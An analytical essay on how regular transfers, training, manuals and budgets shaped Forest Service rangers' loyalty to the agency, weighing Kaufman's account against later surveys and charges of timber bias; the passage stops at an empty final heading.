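Transfers helped expose what a ranger had done because another forester took over his district. If a ranger had let a family graze 300 cattle on a permit for 240, his successor would inherit the permit file, count the herd in the autumn and hear from the family that the last ranger had never minded. The successor would have a reason to report the extra cattle, since his superiors might otherwise blame him for the worn-out grass. A ranger who expected to be replaced within three years therefore had to think about what his successor would find.

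This check was probably weaker than it sounds. The Forest History Society describes how a successor might report inconsistencies, but also says that foresters rarely questioned a colleague's decisions. The new ranger would soon have a successor of his own, so he might prefer a custom of leaving old mistakes alone. None of the people who explained the transfers, from Albertson to Williams, gave detection as a reason for them. It was most likely a by-product, which Kaufman recognized as a form of control.

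Kaufman also noticed that the Service became the one constant in a ranger's life, which could make him loyal to it. His town, his neighbours and his children's school changed every few years, while the manual, the forms and many of his colleagues stayed the same. In her summary of Kaufman, Apple calls this an "added effect", which implies a by-product. But she introduces the passage by saying that the agency used its procedures to reinforce voluntary conformity as well as for their stated purposes, which sounds more deliberate.

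The two statements are consistent if the Service's leaders moved men for other reasons but saw, and welcomed, that transfers made rangers more attached to the agency. That seems the most likely reading, since neither Albertson's announcement nor Williams's list of benefits mentions loyalty as a goal. The leaders also cut back on moves when money ran short, though this is only weak evidence, because a tight budget also forces people to give up things they value. If loyalty was a side effect, nobody chose the interval of two to three years to produce it, and a longer or shorter stay might have attached rangers to the Service just as well.

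## Why moving officials can attach them to the agency

Even if the Service was the one constant in a ranger's life, that alone does not explain his loyalty. People don't grow attached to everything that stays the same in their lives, and a ranger could also serve faithfully out of habit, ambition or pride in his work.

### What identification means

The usual definition of identification comes from Herbert Simon, one of the three writers Kaufman credited with prompting his study. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon wrote that a person identifies with a group when he weighs his options by their consequences for that group. By this definition, a ranger who grumbles about headquarters still identifies with the Service if he bases his decisions on what would be best for it. Pride in his uniform would not be enough if he decided by what suits his neighbours.

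Simon warned that identification can also lead to decisions that are not best for the organization. For example, a ranger might identify with his own district and fight for a larger share of the budget than its forests need. Transfers could reduce this bias, since a ranger who has run three districts and expects to run a fourth has less reason to favour any one of them.

Suppose a sawmill is short of logs, and its owner asks the ranger to hold next year's timber sale this year. The ranger's instructions don't cover this. If he identifies with the Service, he asks whether an early sale would help or harm the Service's work on that forest. If he is merely obedient, he waits for an order. Simon used the term "zone of acceptance" for the range of orders that a subordinate will carry out without examining them. Obedience of this kind lets leaders control only what they thought to give orders about.

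An ambitious ranger considers how a timber sale will look in his next efficiency rating. He may well make the same choice as a ranger who identifies with the Service, but he might choose differently in the year before he retires. A ranger loyal to forestry asks whether the trees are ready to cut, and he would oppose the Service if it ordered bad forestry.

In the 1950s these motives usually led to the same behavior, so an observer could seldom tell which was at work. They conflicted in the career of Claude Ferguson, which O'Leary (2009) describes in *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves*. Ferguson joined the Service in Missouri in 1940 as a fire lookout, while still in high school. He later worked in Wisconsin, served as a ranger in Illinois and Upper Michigan, and in 1966 became supervisor of the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana. He stepped down in 1971 but stayed on the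 forest's staff. His successor decided to open trails to motorcycles on land Ferguson thought too fragile for them. In October 1974 Ferguson gave a conservation group an affidavit for its lawsuit against the Service, and a federal court halted the trails five days after the group filed suit.

Ferguson plainly broke the rules, which forbade employees to help anyone bring a claim against the government. Yet he argued largely from the Service's own trail standards and spending rules, and he warned that injured riders would sue the Service. He judged the trails partly by their effect on the agency, so by Simon's definition he identified with it even while defying its officers. He also called himself "professionally sick" at what he saw, which suggests loyalty to forestry as well. O'Leary relies heavily on Ferguson's own account, which may overstate his loyalty because people who break rules for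 a cause rarely describe themselves as disloyal.

Foresters seldom had to choose between the Service and their profession. According to Apple, surveys in the 1980s found that conflict between the two troubled newly hired biologists more than new foresters. The Service had hired the biologists largely because environmental law forced it to, and colleagues sometimes saw their professional objections as disloyalty.

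### The argument and its weak points

Kaufman's remark about continuity suggests an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. An officer needs time in a place to become attached to its people.
2. Transfers cut that time short.
3. The agency stays the same from one post to the next.
4. People become attached to what stays the same.
5. Transferred officers therefore come to identify with the agency.

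**Local attachment needs time.** A ranger who has known a family for one summer will find it easier to refuse them than one who has watched their children grow up. But ranchers can influence a ranger before he becomes attached to them, because he relies on them for information. A new ranger may depend on them more than an experienced one does, since he does not know which springs dry up in August or which fences hold and has to ask. If he leaves after two or three years, his successor has to start asking again. Transfers could therefore make rangers less fond of the ranchers while leaving them just as dependent on what the ranchers tell them.

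Some officials also form local attachments before they join the agency. Robert Torheim, a ranger in the 1950s who later ran the Service's Montana region, described his career to an interviewer in *Management Technology in the U.S. Forest Service* (1980). At 17 he spent a year on the North Bend district near Seattle, in a camp of the Civilian Conservation Corps, the Depression-era work programme. When he joined the Service as a forester in 1948, it happened to send him to the same district.

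Transfers shorten the time rangers have to form local ties. Suppose neighbours need three years to win a ranger over. A ranger who moved every two and a half years would never stay long enough, while one who moved every ten years would spend seven years of each stay past that point. Actual stays varied too much for the effect to be this clear. Ferguson, for instance, had worked in the same Indiana office for eight years when he supplied his affidavit, and he belonged to the conservation group that sued.

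The more serious difficulty is that a transfer separates a ranger from particular ranchers but doesn't end his sympathy for ranching. If he has come to see the range as his neighbours see it, he takes that view to the next district, where other ranchers will want the same things. This can matter most when he moves between similar posts, such as two cattle districts. Torheim's posts were very different. His first district as ranger was on the dry eastern side of Washington's Cascade Mountains. His second was at Quinault, on the Olympic Peninsula, which gets 12 to 15 feet of rain a year, and from there he went to a staff job in southern Oregon, which gets 20 inches. Sympathies he formed in one of these places would have been of little use in the next.

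**The agency stays the same.** The Service was not entirely constant, since each transfer gave a ranger a new supervisor and new colleagues. Torheim thought that the regions differed as noticeably as society does in different parts of the country. A ranger's wife and children also moved with him, and he kept his training as a forester. He might have stayed loyal to his family or his profession through every move and regarded the Service only as the employer that paid for both.

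These attachments need not compete, however. A ranger's family usually lived in a Service house, sometimes among other Service families, which strengthened his tie to the agency if they liked the life and gave him a reason to leave if they hated it. Loyalty to forestry is harder to separate from loyalty to the Service. Mountain Journal reports that new employees came out of the forestry schools with common values and a shared sense that they were supporting the nation's post-war prosperity. For such men, being a good forester meant much the same as being a good Service man, so their behaviour in the 1950s cannot show which of the two they were loyal to.

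The premise that people become attached to what stays the same is the weakest as it stands. A man gets the same tax form wherever he lives, but he feels no loyalty to the tax office. The Service also caused the upheaval itself. A ranger whose children had to change schools again knew who had ordered the move, and he might have resented the Service all the more because he could not get away from it.

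A more plausible version of the premise is that people grow attached to whatever helps them in unfamiliar surroundings. At a new station the Service gave a ranger a house, familiar work, a position in the town and colleagues who had made similar moves. But loyalty would then depend on how well the Service treated him, and it did not treat every transferred man well. Torheim recalled that his region had "certain Siberias", disagreeable districts to which it moved rangers, usually ones who had failed on a fire. Those moves probably did not have the same effect as a move to a better post.

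**Transferred officers therefore identify with the agency.** Even if all four premises are true, transferred officers might be loyal because the less loyal ones had left. Suppose that 60 of 100 new foresters identify with the agency and 40 do not, and that over several transfers a tenth of the first group and half of the second resign. The agency keeps 54 who identify with it and 20 who do not, so the loyal share rises from 60 to 73 percent although nobody has changed their mind.

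The chief might not care whether transfers made foresters loyal or only sorted out those unwilling to move, since he ends up with a loyal corps either way. But if transfers only sorted people, the Service gained its unity by losing foresters, some of whom may have been loyal men whose wives had careers. Men might also have been loyal before their first transfer. Torheim said that he and many of his contemporaries had worked for the Service as students and were "already in the outfit" by the time they received permanent appointments. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to measure the same people's loyalty before and after they moved.

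Large companies also transfer managers, often abroad. Edström (1977), writing with Jay Galbraith, distinguished transfers that fill a post or develop a manager's skills from transfers that socialize him, meaning that he absorbs the company's way of doing things. They suggested that socializing transfers also create a network of managers who know and talk to one another across countries. Headquarters can then leave more decisions to the people on the spot than it could if it relied on impersonal rules.

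A ranger who had worked on four forests also knew people on all of them and could ask how they had handled a problem. Their advice might keep him in line with Service practice whether or not he felt any special loyalty. However, Edström and Galbraith offered their account as hypotheses for others to test. In *An analysis of the functions of international transfer of managers in MNCs*, Harzing (2001) later studied 212 foreign subsidiaries of multinational companies. She found that the importance of the three purposes (filling posts, developing managers and keeping control) varied with the company's home country. If companies transfer managers for such different purposes, moving people may not always socialize them.

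### What else made rangers willing and able

Edström and Galbraith also proposed that organizations add new methods of control to old ones rather than replace them. The Forest Service fits this description, since it moved its rangers and also had a thick manual. Kaufman argued that a ranger needs both the will and the capacity to conform. A willing ranger who lacks the skill to carry out a decision will do it badly, and a skilled ranger who strongly opposes the decision may do just as much damage.

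The Service began by selecting people who were likely to have both skill and a liking for the work. A forestry degree was evidence of the first, and choosing a forestry career suggested the second. The Service also sought out recruits. Arnold Standing, who worked for it from 1918 to 1963, spent the winter of 1936–37 lecturing at forestry schools in the South, East and Midwest and setting up a recruiting system there, according to the introduction to his official diaries, *Arnold R. "Barney" Standing Diaries* (2011).

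Training after entry taught people to judge as their colleagues did. Standing's diary for June 1926 shows how this worked in a small crew that he and a colleague led on Utah's Uinta forest. The men were mapping the plants on the range, which meant estimating by eye how densely they grew. Standing gave out the equipment on 8 June, and three days later he decided to dismiss a man who knew nothing about plants and seemed to have poor judgement. On 18 June he went over another man's work, listed his faults, including inconsistent estimates, and hoped that the mistakes might "humble him a little". By 21 June he could write that the crew's estimates were "fairly uniform". Correction and one dismissal had achieved this in two weeks, without any transfers.

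Because the Service promoted from within, a ranger's superiors had usually done his job. In Torheim's time, a forester and his immediate superior worked out which posts he might be qualified for next. The Service kept standing lists of candidates, and an official with a vacancy chose from the list instead of taking applications. Such a system rewards a man who convincingly pretends to identify with the agency as much as one who really does, because his next job depends on how his superiors see him.

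The Service also had its own symbols and vocabulary. Torheim recalled that the first uniform was military in style and that many senior men in the 1920s had served in the First World War. These symbols probably mattered more to people who moved, because a ranger new to a town was known there chiefly by his uniform until people learned his name.

Kaufman listed the work diary among the devices for detecting departures from policy, but Talking About Organizations describes diaries as a normative control, which works through a person's sense of what he ought to do. Standing's entries suggest how a diary could do both. He wrote in pocket-sized books, most of them on an official government form, and accounted even for days off. One Sunday he noted that he had done no official work and had studied all day. His superiors could check such a record, and a man who has to describe each day in terms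 of official work also learns to see his days that way.

Inspection similarly served two purposes. Torheim said that inspectors checked the quality and quantity of the men's work but also coached and trained them, and that inspection kept the decentralized system "glued together". He had directed employee training for the whole Service, so he was probably inclined to see an inspection as a lesson, while a ranger in trouble may have seen it differently.

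Nearly all of these devices would have worked on a ranger who never moved. Standing stayed on the Uinta forest for 12 years, from 1924 to 1936, and showed no lack of commitment to the Service afterwards. From 1954, during the years that Kaufman described, he was in charge of personnel for the region that covered Utah.

### How a ranger could conform and feel free

Preformed decisions reduced the number of choices that depended on the ranger's loyalty. Kaufman's chapter on them covers three kinds. Some rules authorized, directed or forbade an action outright. Others required a ranger to clear a proposal with higher officials before he acted. In the 1970s, for example, nobody on the Hoosier forest could build a trail steeper than 15 percent until the regional forester had approved that project. The third kind, budgets and work plans, set in advance how much of each type of work a district would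 do.

Money may have been the most effective of the three. Torheim recalled that a ranger and his staff wrote a detailed programme for the year on ledger forms, but only after they knew how much money they had for each activity. Hendee described the specialists in the supervisor's office as advisers, but Torheim recalled that, until a reorganization in the 1970s, they could also give a ranger directions in their own fields. They also had a large say in allocating funds, and a ranger who ignored them might not have enough money to do the job. A budget that paid for timber sales could keep him from building campgrounds without anyone forbidding it.

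In a hypothetical month, rules, clearances and budgets settle 80 of a ranger's 100 decisions. He makes the other 20 himself, and his training and outlook lead him to decide 18 of them as the chief would have. The district therefore matches headquarters on 98 decisions. If he had no loyalty and matched the chief on only half of the 20, the total would still be 90, so an observer who saw 98 percent agreement could easily overestimate the effect of loyalty.

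Kaufman called the ranger's part in this voluntary conformity. Apple, drawing on Tipple and Wellman, writes that rangers felt they were exercising a great deal of discretion, yet the organization generally approved of what they did. A former employee who read Kaufman after his first season in the Service gives a less flattering picture in *FS story of the week remote but not remote enough* (2020). He came to think of rangers as medieval lords who owed allegiance to a king and could make some decisions within the framework the king set.

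A ranger ran into the limits of that framework only if he wanted something outside it. Horace Cooper, Torheim's predecessor at the Naches district in Washington, believed he could do anything the manual did not expressly forbid. Around 1950 his supervisor, Herb Plumb, arrived with Cooper's promotion papers and noticed a new covered passage between the ranger's house and the garage, which he had not approved. Winters there brought four feet of snow, and Torheim, who later lived in the house, was glad of the passage. Plumb showed Cooper the promotion papers, tore them up and threw them away.

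Torheim heard the story from Cooper, who liked to tell it, so it may have been embellished over the years. It still suggests why other rangers felt free. They worked under the same supervisors and the same manual, but a ranger who would have asked Plumb's permission anyway never saw him tear anything up.

Whether this counts as real freedom is open to argument. A conforming ranger acted on his own reasons and could usually explain them, unlike a man following orders he dislikes. But the Service had picked him partly for those reasons and then strengthened them. O'Leary quotes Kaufman as writing that the Service set out to manipulate "the intellects and wills" of its members. Perhaps the fairest test is whether a ranger would still have held his views after learning how the Service had encouraged them. Many foresters might have passed, since they had chosen the profession before the Service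 chose them. Kaufman also recognized that the methods could fail. He wrote that all such influences pass through "a screen of individual values, concepts, and images", and Cooper and Ferguson had both gone through the same system as everyone else.

### Two imaginary agencies

Since the real Service used all its devices at once, it helps to imagine agencies that used only some of them.

The first agency moves its officers every two and a half years and does nothing else to unite them. It hires people from any background, each office writes its own rules, and after a move an officer never meets his old colleagues again. Transfers would still weaken his local ties, because he would leave each town before he knew it well. But hardly anything about the agency would stay the same except the pay cheque, so it would not be the constant in his life that the argument assumes. He would probably give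 his loyalty to his family or his trade, much as a doctor who fills in at one hospital after another is likely to feel more loyal to medicine than to any of them. Ranchers might struggle to capture such an officer, but headquarters would have just as much trouble inspiring him.

The second agency recruits foresters from the same schools, trains them together, and gives them one manual, one uniform and regular inspections, but it assigns each of them to one district for life. These officers would probably identify with the agency from the start, as Torheim and his friends did. They would also form ties to the people in their districts. After fifteen years, an officer might judge a timber stand exactly as he was taught and still be unable to bring himself to reduce his neighbour's herd. He would differ noticeably from a transferred ranger only when the agency's policy hurt people he knew.

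If both guesses are right, transfers do little for identification by themselves but may add to it where people already have a common training. Invented scores out of 100 for how strongly officers identify with their agency make the point clearer:

| | No common training | Common training |
|---|---|---|
| **Officers stay in one post** | 20 | 60 |
| **Officers move regularly** | 20 | 75 |

With these numbers, transfers add 15 points in an agency like the Forest Service and nothing in the agency that gives its officers no common training, so their effect on loyalty depends on the agency. Kaufman's five rangers are all in the bottom right-hand cell. The figure above that cell is a guess, and it would be higher than 75 if long service in one place attached people to the agency more firmly than moving did.

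## What surveys of Forest Service staff show about loyalty

Kaufman judged rangers' loyalty by watching them work. In the late 1960s, Hall, Schneider and Nygren tried to measure it by surveying Forest Service staff in the agency's Eastern Region. They published the results in 1970 as *Personal Factors in Organizational Identification* in *Administrative Science Quarterly*.

### How the first survey measured identification

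The survey asked people how far they agreed with eight statements about the Service, on a seven-point scale. Some statements express pride in the agency and its tradition of public service. Others are about the person's own career, such as whether it had been satisfactory and whether he would choose the Service again if he had his life to live over. One is that his values and the Service's are very similar. Each person's score is the average of his answers, from 1 for strong agreement with every statement to 7 for strong disagreement, so a low score means strong identification with the Service. *Line Officers' Views on Stated USDA Forest Service Values* (Kennedy, Haynes and Zhou 2005) uses the same statements and prints them in full.

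Pride in the Service and contentment with one's career are not enough to count as loyalty by Simon's definition, and only the statement about shared values comes close to it. Anyone who has done well scores high on the career statements, whatever they base their decisions on.

Kennedy and colleagues list the 1970 scores of 133 people. The 42 district rangers averaged 1.39, between strong and moderate agreement, and the 39 people on the district staffs averaged 1.62. Hall and colleagues found stronger identification among people who had served longer, who were more committed to public service (which the researchers treated as the agency's central goal), or whose work satisfied "higher-order" needs such as achievement and personal growth. Higher-ranking people also identified more strongly, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for length of service.

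The result on rank is some evidence against a large effect of transfers. An officer usually had to move to win promotion, so among men with the same length of service, those of higher rank had probably moved more often. If each move had added much to their loyalty, the higher-ranking men should have identified more strongly with the Forest Service, but they did not. However, rangers who were never promoted also moved between districts, so the difference in moves may have been small. With only about 133 people, the researchers also could not have distinguished a correlation weaker than about 0.17 from chance (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one).

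Hall and colleagues did not mention transfers when they explained their results. They suggested that the Service attracted and recruited people who already wanted to serve the public, and that these people readily identified with it, which made their work more satisfying. This explanation implies that much of the rangers' loyalty came from the kind of people who joined.

### Careers in one organization and in several

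Hall and Schneider followed this up in the same journal in 1972, comparing foresters with researchers. According to *Correlates of Organization Identification and Commitment* (Gould, 1975), a doctoral dissertation that Hall supervised, they found that identification was stronger in people with longer service if they had spent their careers in one organization, but that length of service made no difference among people who had worked for several.

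This fits the argument that a transferred officer grows attached to the agency because it stays the same. A forester who changes districts keeps his employer, while a researcher who changes laboratories may not. But many people who spend a whole career with one employer stay because they already identify with it. Foresters and researchers also differ in training and daily work. Hall and Schneider contrast changing employers with keeping one, so their comparison can't show whether a forester who moved often was more loyal than one who stayed in one place.

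Other researchers disagreed about whether identification with an organization increases with tenure. Gould cites a 1971 study by Lee that found it did among research scientists, and a 1969 study by Brown that found no such link in a government agency where few lower-level employees changed employers. Hall and colleagues attributed Brown's result to the use of group averages. Gould suggested instead that a union, a profession or something else might compete with the employer for people's loyalty. There was little such competition for foresters' loyalty in the 1950s.

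Gould also surveyed 60 employees of a county social agency and 36 managers taking a university course. Among the managers, identification depended chiefly on satisfaction with the work, satisfaction with promotion prospects, and tenure, which together accounted for 62 percent of the variation. The group was small and from outside the Service, but the result suggests that a survey of rangers that counted only moves might attribute to the moves loyalty that the accompanying promotions had produced.

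Gould distinguished identification from commitment, which he defined as wanting to stay in an organization, accepting its goals and being willing to work hard for them. He concluded that the two need not go together, since some people stay mainly because leaving would be difficult. A forester with twenty years' service and few other employers nearby might be committed in this sense without feeling that the Service's aims were his own.

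### Later surveys

According to Apple, Twight and Lyden (1988) concluded that rangers were so committed to the agency that they avoided pursuing the conflicting goals of the different groups who used the forests. Their paper, *Multiple Use vs. Organizational Commitment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Forest Science*, used a 1981 survey. Brown and Harris report that 400 district rangers and 57 forest supervisors responded to it.

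They relied on A. E. Reichers, who argued that people who serve groups with clashing goals come to feel divided and so become less committed to the organization as a whole. Twight and Lyden found no such division among the rangers. This is only indirect evidence of loyalty to the agency, because rangers who already shared the same views before joining would also have shown no division. Twight and his colleagues thought that hiring from one profession, promoting from within and regularly transferring staff had kept out people with other views. Like Kaufman, though, they could not tell which of these practices mattered.

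Other researchers reused Hall's eight statements. Bullis (1984) put them to a sample from the whole Service for a doctoral dissertation, *Communication as Unobtrusive Control*. James Kennedy and Thomas Quigley used them in a 1989 survey for a conference of forest supervisors in Tucson, Arizona, and Kennedy and colleagues used them with line officers for another such conference in 2004. The scores below come from the 2005 report, with the number of respondents in brackets. Lower scores mean stronger identification.

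| Post | 1970 | 1984 | 1989 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest supervisors | – | 1.60 (18) | 1.87 (112) | 1.75 (100) |
| District rangers | 1.39 (42) | 2.06 (67) | 2.41 (123) | 1.85 (111) |
| Regional staff | 1.15 (18) | 2.16 (38) | 2.99 (186) | – |
| Forest staff | 1.59 (34) | 2.61 (31) | 3.08 (512) | – |
| District staff | 1.62 (39) | 2.65 (88) | 3.22 (616) | – |

Identification with the Forest Service weakened in every group until 1989 and had partly recovered among line officers by 2004. Even in 1989, district staffs, who scored lowest, came close to "slightly agree" on average. Staff had become somewhat less enthusiastic about the Service, but probably few were hostile to it.

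These later figures have had less outside checking than the journal articles. Brown and Harris cite the 1989 results as unpublished and call the sample "comparatively small" and select. But Kennedy and colleagues give 1989 scores for 1,595 people, twelve times as many as in 1970, so Brown and Harris may have seen only an early part of the results. The Service's research catalogue lists *Line officers' views on stated USDA Forest Service values* as "informally refereed", a lighter check than most journals apply. The 1970 scores also come from a single region, so part of the drop between 1970 and 1984 may reflect how that region differed from the rest of the country.

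Bullis's dissertation, which drew on interviews, questionnaires and observation of meetings, is the closest thing to evidence about transfers. Bullis reports that the Service was using frequent transfers less than it once had and that staff identification with the agency had fallen, as one would expect if transfers made people loyal. But the Service was also making less use of its symbols, isolated offices, indoctrination sessions and selection of similar people. Any of these changes, or events outside the agency, could have lowered identification.

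The makeup of the staff had also changed. Bullis found that foresters identified more strongly than other employees, so average identification would fall as the Service hired more biologists and other specialists, even if no individual's identification changed. That can't be the whole explanation, because among line officers the share of foresters dropped from 48 percent in 1989 to 32 percent in 2004 while identification grew stronger. Length of service doesn't explain the decline either, because Brown and Harris found that rangers' average experience rose from 18.6 years in 1981 to 20.5 in 1990 while their identification weakened.

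The recovery by 2004 may have had nothing to do with transfers. Line officers in 2004 saw the agency's priorities as closer to their own than line officers had in 1989, and people identify more easily with an organization whose priorities they share.

### How loyalty could rise with moves that do nothing

An officer who has moved five times has usually served longer than one who has moved once, and has probably been promoted more often. He has also agreed to each move and stayed while some of his colleagues resigned. Any of these could be associated with a high score on Hall's statements.

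Resignations are especially hard to allow for, because a survey of current staff leaves out everyone who has left. In a 2004 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 86 percent of the line officers who responded said they would choose to work for the Service again. Four in five respondents had joined by 1985, so anyone who joined by then and regretted it had had at least 18 years to leave.

An invented example shows how far this could mislead a researcher. Suppose each intake of foresters contains 80 devoted people, who would score 90 out of 100 on a loyalty test, and 80 doubtful people, who would score 40. Nobody's score ever changes. Each time an intake moves, half of its remaining doubtful members resign and all the devoted members stay. A researcher then tests four intakes on the same day.

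| Moves so far (invented figures) | Devoted people left | Doubtful people left | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 73 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 84 |

The average loyalty score rises by 19 points over three moves. The results would be the same whether the doubtful people resigned because they hated moving or would have resigned anyway. Transfers made the corps more loyal only in the first case, by driving those people out.

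This pattern is plausible for the Service. *Career development of range conservationists in their first three years* reports that most recruits were already settling into a long-term commitment to the agency and their profession, while about 20 percent were having trouble adjusting. If most of that 20 percent later left, the remaining recruits would look more loyal as a group than the original intake. Generations can also differ from the start. In a nationwide survey published in *Rural Sociology*, Cramer, Kennedy and colleagues (1993) found that new district rangers were better educated and came from more varied backgrounds. A researcher comparing them with older rangers might mistake a difference in background for an effect of long service.

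Holding tenure constant only partly solves the problem. Among foresters with ten years' service, those who moved four times may have been keener from the start than those who moved once, or their superiors may have picked them out early as future supervisors. But if supervisors sent failing foresters to unpleasant districts, as Torheim remembered, some frequent movers would have good reason to resent the Service, and transfers would look worse for loyalty than they were.

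Researchers can't count moves from the 2004 answers because Kennedy and colleagues asked how many years people had spent in each of eight kinds of post, from district staff to the chief's office, but not how many times they had moved. Someone with nine years as a district ranger might have spent them all on one district or divided them among four.

### A study that could settle it

It is practical to survey the same rangers before and after they move. *An examination of the relationship of structural and attitudinal variables* used a 1975 survey of park and forest rangers in Virginia and a 1980 follow-up of the same sample. It also measured commitment to the occupation separately from commitment to the organization, which a study of foresters would need to do too. *An assessment of occupational and organizational commitment*, based on 120 park and forest rangers, found that the influences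 on commitment differed somewhat between occupations and warned against applying results from one group to another, so the Virginia results may not hold for the Forest Service.

Following people over time would still leave it unclear why some of them moved and others did not. The cleanest solution is a lottery among officers equally qualified for a move, with the winners moving now and the others three years later. Until then, the officers still waiting show what would have happened to the winners without a transfer. An agency that refused to draw lots could stagger the moves by a rule unrelated to loyalty, such as the month in which a person joined, though researchers would have to check that managers followed it.

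The researchers would also have to keep track of people who resign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 officers win the lottery and 20 of them resign rather than move. The 80 who remain average 75 on the loyalty test, and the 20 who left would have averaged 50, so the average for all 100 would be 70. If the officers still waiting also average 70, moving has not changed average loyalty. Testing only the officers who remained would show a gain of five points, all of it due to the resignations.

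Such a study would need a large agency, because it would take about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The Service may have moved roughly that many rangers in a year in the 1950s.

Hall's eight statements measure pride and satisfaction better than they measure how people make decisions, so they would be a poor test on their own. The researchers could give both groups the same written cases, such as a mill owner who wants an earlier timber sale or a long-established family whose herd is over its limit, and ask each officer what he would do and why. They could then see whether the officers who had moved gave more weight to the agency's aims, and whether they were stricter with the neighbours.

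## When the loyal agency is itself one-sided

Even if such a study showed that transfers shift rangers' loyalty from their districts to the Forest Service, the national forests would benefit only if the Service's aims were sound. If headquarters overestimates how fast trees grow, a ranger who has just arrived from another state will sell too much timber in good faith, and he won't know the district well enough to notice the mistake.

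### Kaufman's own warning

Kaufman worried about this kind of success from the start, and in the conclusions of *The Forest Ranger* he wrote of "the hazards of managerial success". In his career memoir, *Music of the Squares*, Kaufman (1989) explained that the better the Service became at giving its members a common outlook, the greater the risk that it could not adapt when conditions changed. The finding also disturbed him morally, reminding him of *Brave New World* and *1984*, novels about states that control their citizens' minds, though he never thought the Service went nearly so far.

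Kaufman expected the agency to take offence, so he first sent its officers only the descriptive chapters, to prevent them from later attacking the facts to discredit his conclusions. They raised no objections when they read the conclusions, and he learned much later that they had been delighted with how he portrayed the agency. Their approval isn't evidence that he was right, since most people enjoy praise and read the rest less carefully.

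His reasoning is plausible, though. An agency often learns that a practice is out of date because somebody inside has tried something else or objected. If every ranger judges a stand of timber the same way, the agency has no district where it can see what a different choice would have done to the land.

Kaufman's other research suggests that unity is only one cause of rigidity in organizations. While he was visiting ranger districts, he and Wallace Sayre were also studying the government of New York City, where officials, unions and interest groups agreed on very little. He concluded that neither organization could change easily, the Service because it fitted its key people to the organization as it was, and New York because too many people could delay or block whatever they disliked. Kaufman came to see inflexibility as a nearly inescapable property of organizations. Yet he and Sayre also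 had to explain, in a later edition of their New York study, why the city kept producing new ideas.

The warning was about the future, because the book also concluded, as Apple reports, that the Service was still flexible and open to new ideas. Kaufman wrote an afterword to a reprint in 2006, and he later said that he had found his concern justified. *Evolution of the Forest Service Toward a Learning Organization*, a paper by Forest Service staff, likewise argues that the strengths people admired in the agency kept it from adjusting to social and political change. But an agency can be slow to change without being one-sided, for example if it holds to a fair balance between loggers and hikers.

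### The charge of bias

Tuchmann, Twight and Lyden (1990), in *Constituency Bias in a Federal Career System?*, argued that the Service did lean toward one of its constituencies, the outside groups with a stake in what the agency does. They compared how environmentalists, people from industries that used the forests, and the Service's field-level line officers answered 26 questions about attitudes, preferences and conservation values. They used discriminant analysis to find the weighting of the answers that best separated environmentalists from industrialists, then scored the officers with the same weighting. The officers' scores overlapped heavily with the industrialists' and only slightly with the environmentalists'.

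That is good evidence about what the officers thought, but it doesn't show that industry had influenced them. A forester who wants a steady harvest because he believes forests exist to be used will largely agree with a mill owner who wants the same harvest for profit. Twight himself thought the officers' views came from their profession and their agency. Mohai (1995), in *The Forest Service Since the National Forest Management Act*, summarizes the creed Twight described: nature has value only as far as people can use it, timber is the most important use of a forest, and foresters should cut no more each year than grows. Twight thought officers held to it so firmly that the Service would rather lose political ground than compromise.

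As Brown and Harris report, Twight and his colleagues thought that hiring from one profession, promotion from within and regular transfers had together kept people who sympathized with environmental groups from being promoted. The case against transfers is the weakest of the three, because transfers move officers who favor timber and officers who favor wildlife alike, and the filtering happens when superiors decide whom to promote. Still, transfers probably contributed to the filtering by giving superiors more occasions to choose and by separating officers with unusual opinions from local people who might have backed them. If the Service had moved Claude Ferguson, the Indiana forester whom O'Leary profiled, every two and a half years, he might have been just as unhappy about the motorcycles but had nobody to give his affidavit to.

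### Whether the officers' opinions mattered

Paul Culhane, who had argued in 1981 that the Service held the middle ground between its rival constituencies, replied in print that Forest Service managers had less freedom than at any time in the agency's history, "arguably, no freedom at all", to ignore group pressures and decide by their own values. If he was right, a survey of officers' attitudes reveals little about how they ran the forests, even if they shared the industry's opinions.

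Tuchmann and his colleagues had pointed to the Service's review of its remaining roadless areas between 1977 and 1979. The Service sorted the areas into land it would recommend to Congress as wilderness, land it would open to other uses, and land that needed further study. It assigned 58.3 percent of the land to uses that suited industry and 24.3 percent to wilderness. The remaining 17 percent or so presumably went to further study. This split matches the officers' attitudes, but other explanations would also fit.

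Booth's *Timber Dependency and Wilderness Selection* (1991) gives three possible explanations for the Forest Service's decisions about timber and wilderness. The Service might be acting on its professional values, as Twight thought. It might be arbitrating between interest groups to avoid conflict, as Culhane thought. Or it might be trying to enlarge its budget, because timber sales brought in money and wilderness brought in very little. Under the last explanation, the agency would have favoured timber even if its rangers had balanced opinions.

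Booth's figures for western Oregon show how hard it is to tell a belief in timber from deference to public comment. The Service recommended 14 of 84 roadless areas as wilderness, or 15 percent of the acreage, and opened 67 areas, or 80 percent. An official who believed in timber would have leaned that way, but so would one who merely counted signatures, because the average area drew 8,035 in favour of opening it and 2,133 in favour of wilderness.

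The procedure also left individual managers little discretion. A ten-step sorting method appeared to rank timber and other renewable resources first, minerals and other nonrenewable resources second, the quality of the wilderness third and public preference last. This supports Culhane's point about the manager in the field. It also supports Twight, because somebody in the Service chose the order of the steps, and a bias in that order would affect every forest whether or not the local managers shared it.

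Congress protected more land in western Oregon and Washington than the Service had recommended. It also responded more than the Service did to each state's economic dependence on timber. Booth reasons that an agency acting as a political arbitrator should have recommended roughly what Congress wanted, so the gap is evidence against Culhane's view. But Congress acted in 1984, five years after the Service's review, and the political balance may have shifted by then.

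Brown and Harris replied to Culhane by asking line officers in a survey whether they agreed that the agency "can do little to change the most important policies affecting national forest management", and 65 percent disagreed. This doesn't settle the matter, because the question was about the agency's power, and a ranger could easily believe that the Service had plenty of influence in Washington while he had none. Kaufman's rangers had also felt free, although the system had already made most of their choices.

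A better reply comes from Kaufman's own fieldwork, which Brown and Harris also cite. He found that rangers' resistance had effectively blocked three national policies: controlling private forestry, deliberately burning the woods to reduce fire danger, and buying land. The rangers resisted partly because these policies clashed with their values. So even in the 1950s, when the Service was at its most united, headquarters could not always override a view that many rangers shared. Laws and lawsuits had narrowed a ranger's choices by 1990, but he could still put less effort into work he disliked.

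### Nine years later

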